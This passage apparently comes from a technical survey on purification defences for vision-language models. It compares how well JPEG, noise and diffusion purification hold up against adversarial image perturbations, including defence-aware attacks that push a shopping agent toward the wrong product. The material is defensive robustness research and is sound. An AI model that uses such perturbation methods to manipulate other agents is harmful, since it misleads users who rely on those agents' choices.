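An attacker who knows about the purifier can calculate how each pixel affects the model's answer through the whole chain of denoising steps. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that attacks using this method have broken DiffPure on images and that nobody had published one against CoDefend.

Fu and colleagues found only modest losses when they attacked DiffCAP with knowledge of the defence. With a bound of 8/255, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy through DiffCAP fell from 69.9% to 66.9% on general questions and from 25.1% to 21.7% on text. But the attack was probably weak. The undefended model still scored 23.4% on general questions under the version that ignored the defence, whereas an attack with half that bound had reduced it to zero in their main experiment.

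Lin and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which Qwen3-VL-8B had to choose the requested product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. Some perturbations were designed to survive compression, resizing and blur. With no defence, the model chose correctly on at most 28% of the 60 attacked pages.

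| Defence | Loss on clean pages | Correct, attacker unaware of the defence | Correct, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise of 16 steps | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purification at timestep 200 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

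With a similar loss of accuracy on clean pages, purification protected far more answers than JPEG or added noise, whether or not the attacker knew about it. The simpler defences can look much better against an easier attack. With blur and JPEG settings from an earlier study, accuracy was 95% to 97% against that study's own 8/255 attack, but only 28% to 32% against the perturbations designed to survive such processing.

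Lin and colleagues treat the accuracy results for aware attackers as upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. When they tripled the number of attack steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy with purification at timestep 200 fell from 95% to 80%. Those pages were probably easier than average, since accuracy on the full set was about 51% under the shorter attack.

Purification also leaves broad perturbations mostly intact, for the same reason that it preserves large shapes. After the four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer, smooth perturbations kept a median of 91% of the energy they had in the attacked photograph. The version with more noise was the most robust against attackers who knew about the defence, but its loss of 5.3 points was measured on product photographs 176 pixels wide. The loss would probably be larger on small print, because even the weaker version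 lost about 11 points per copy on text.
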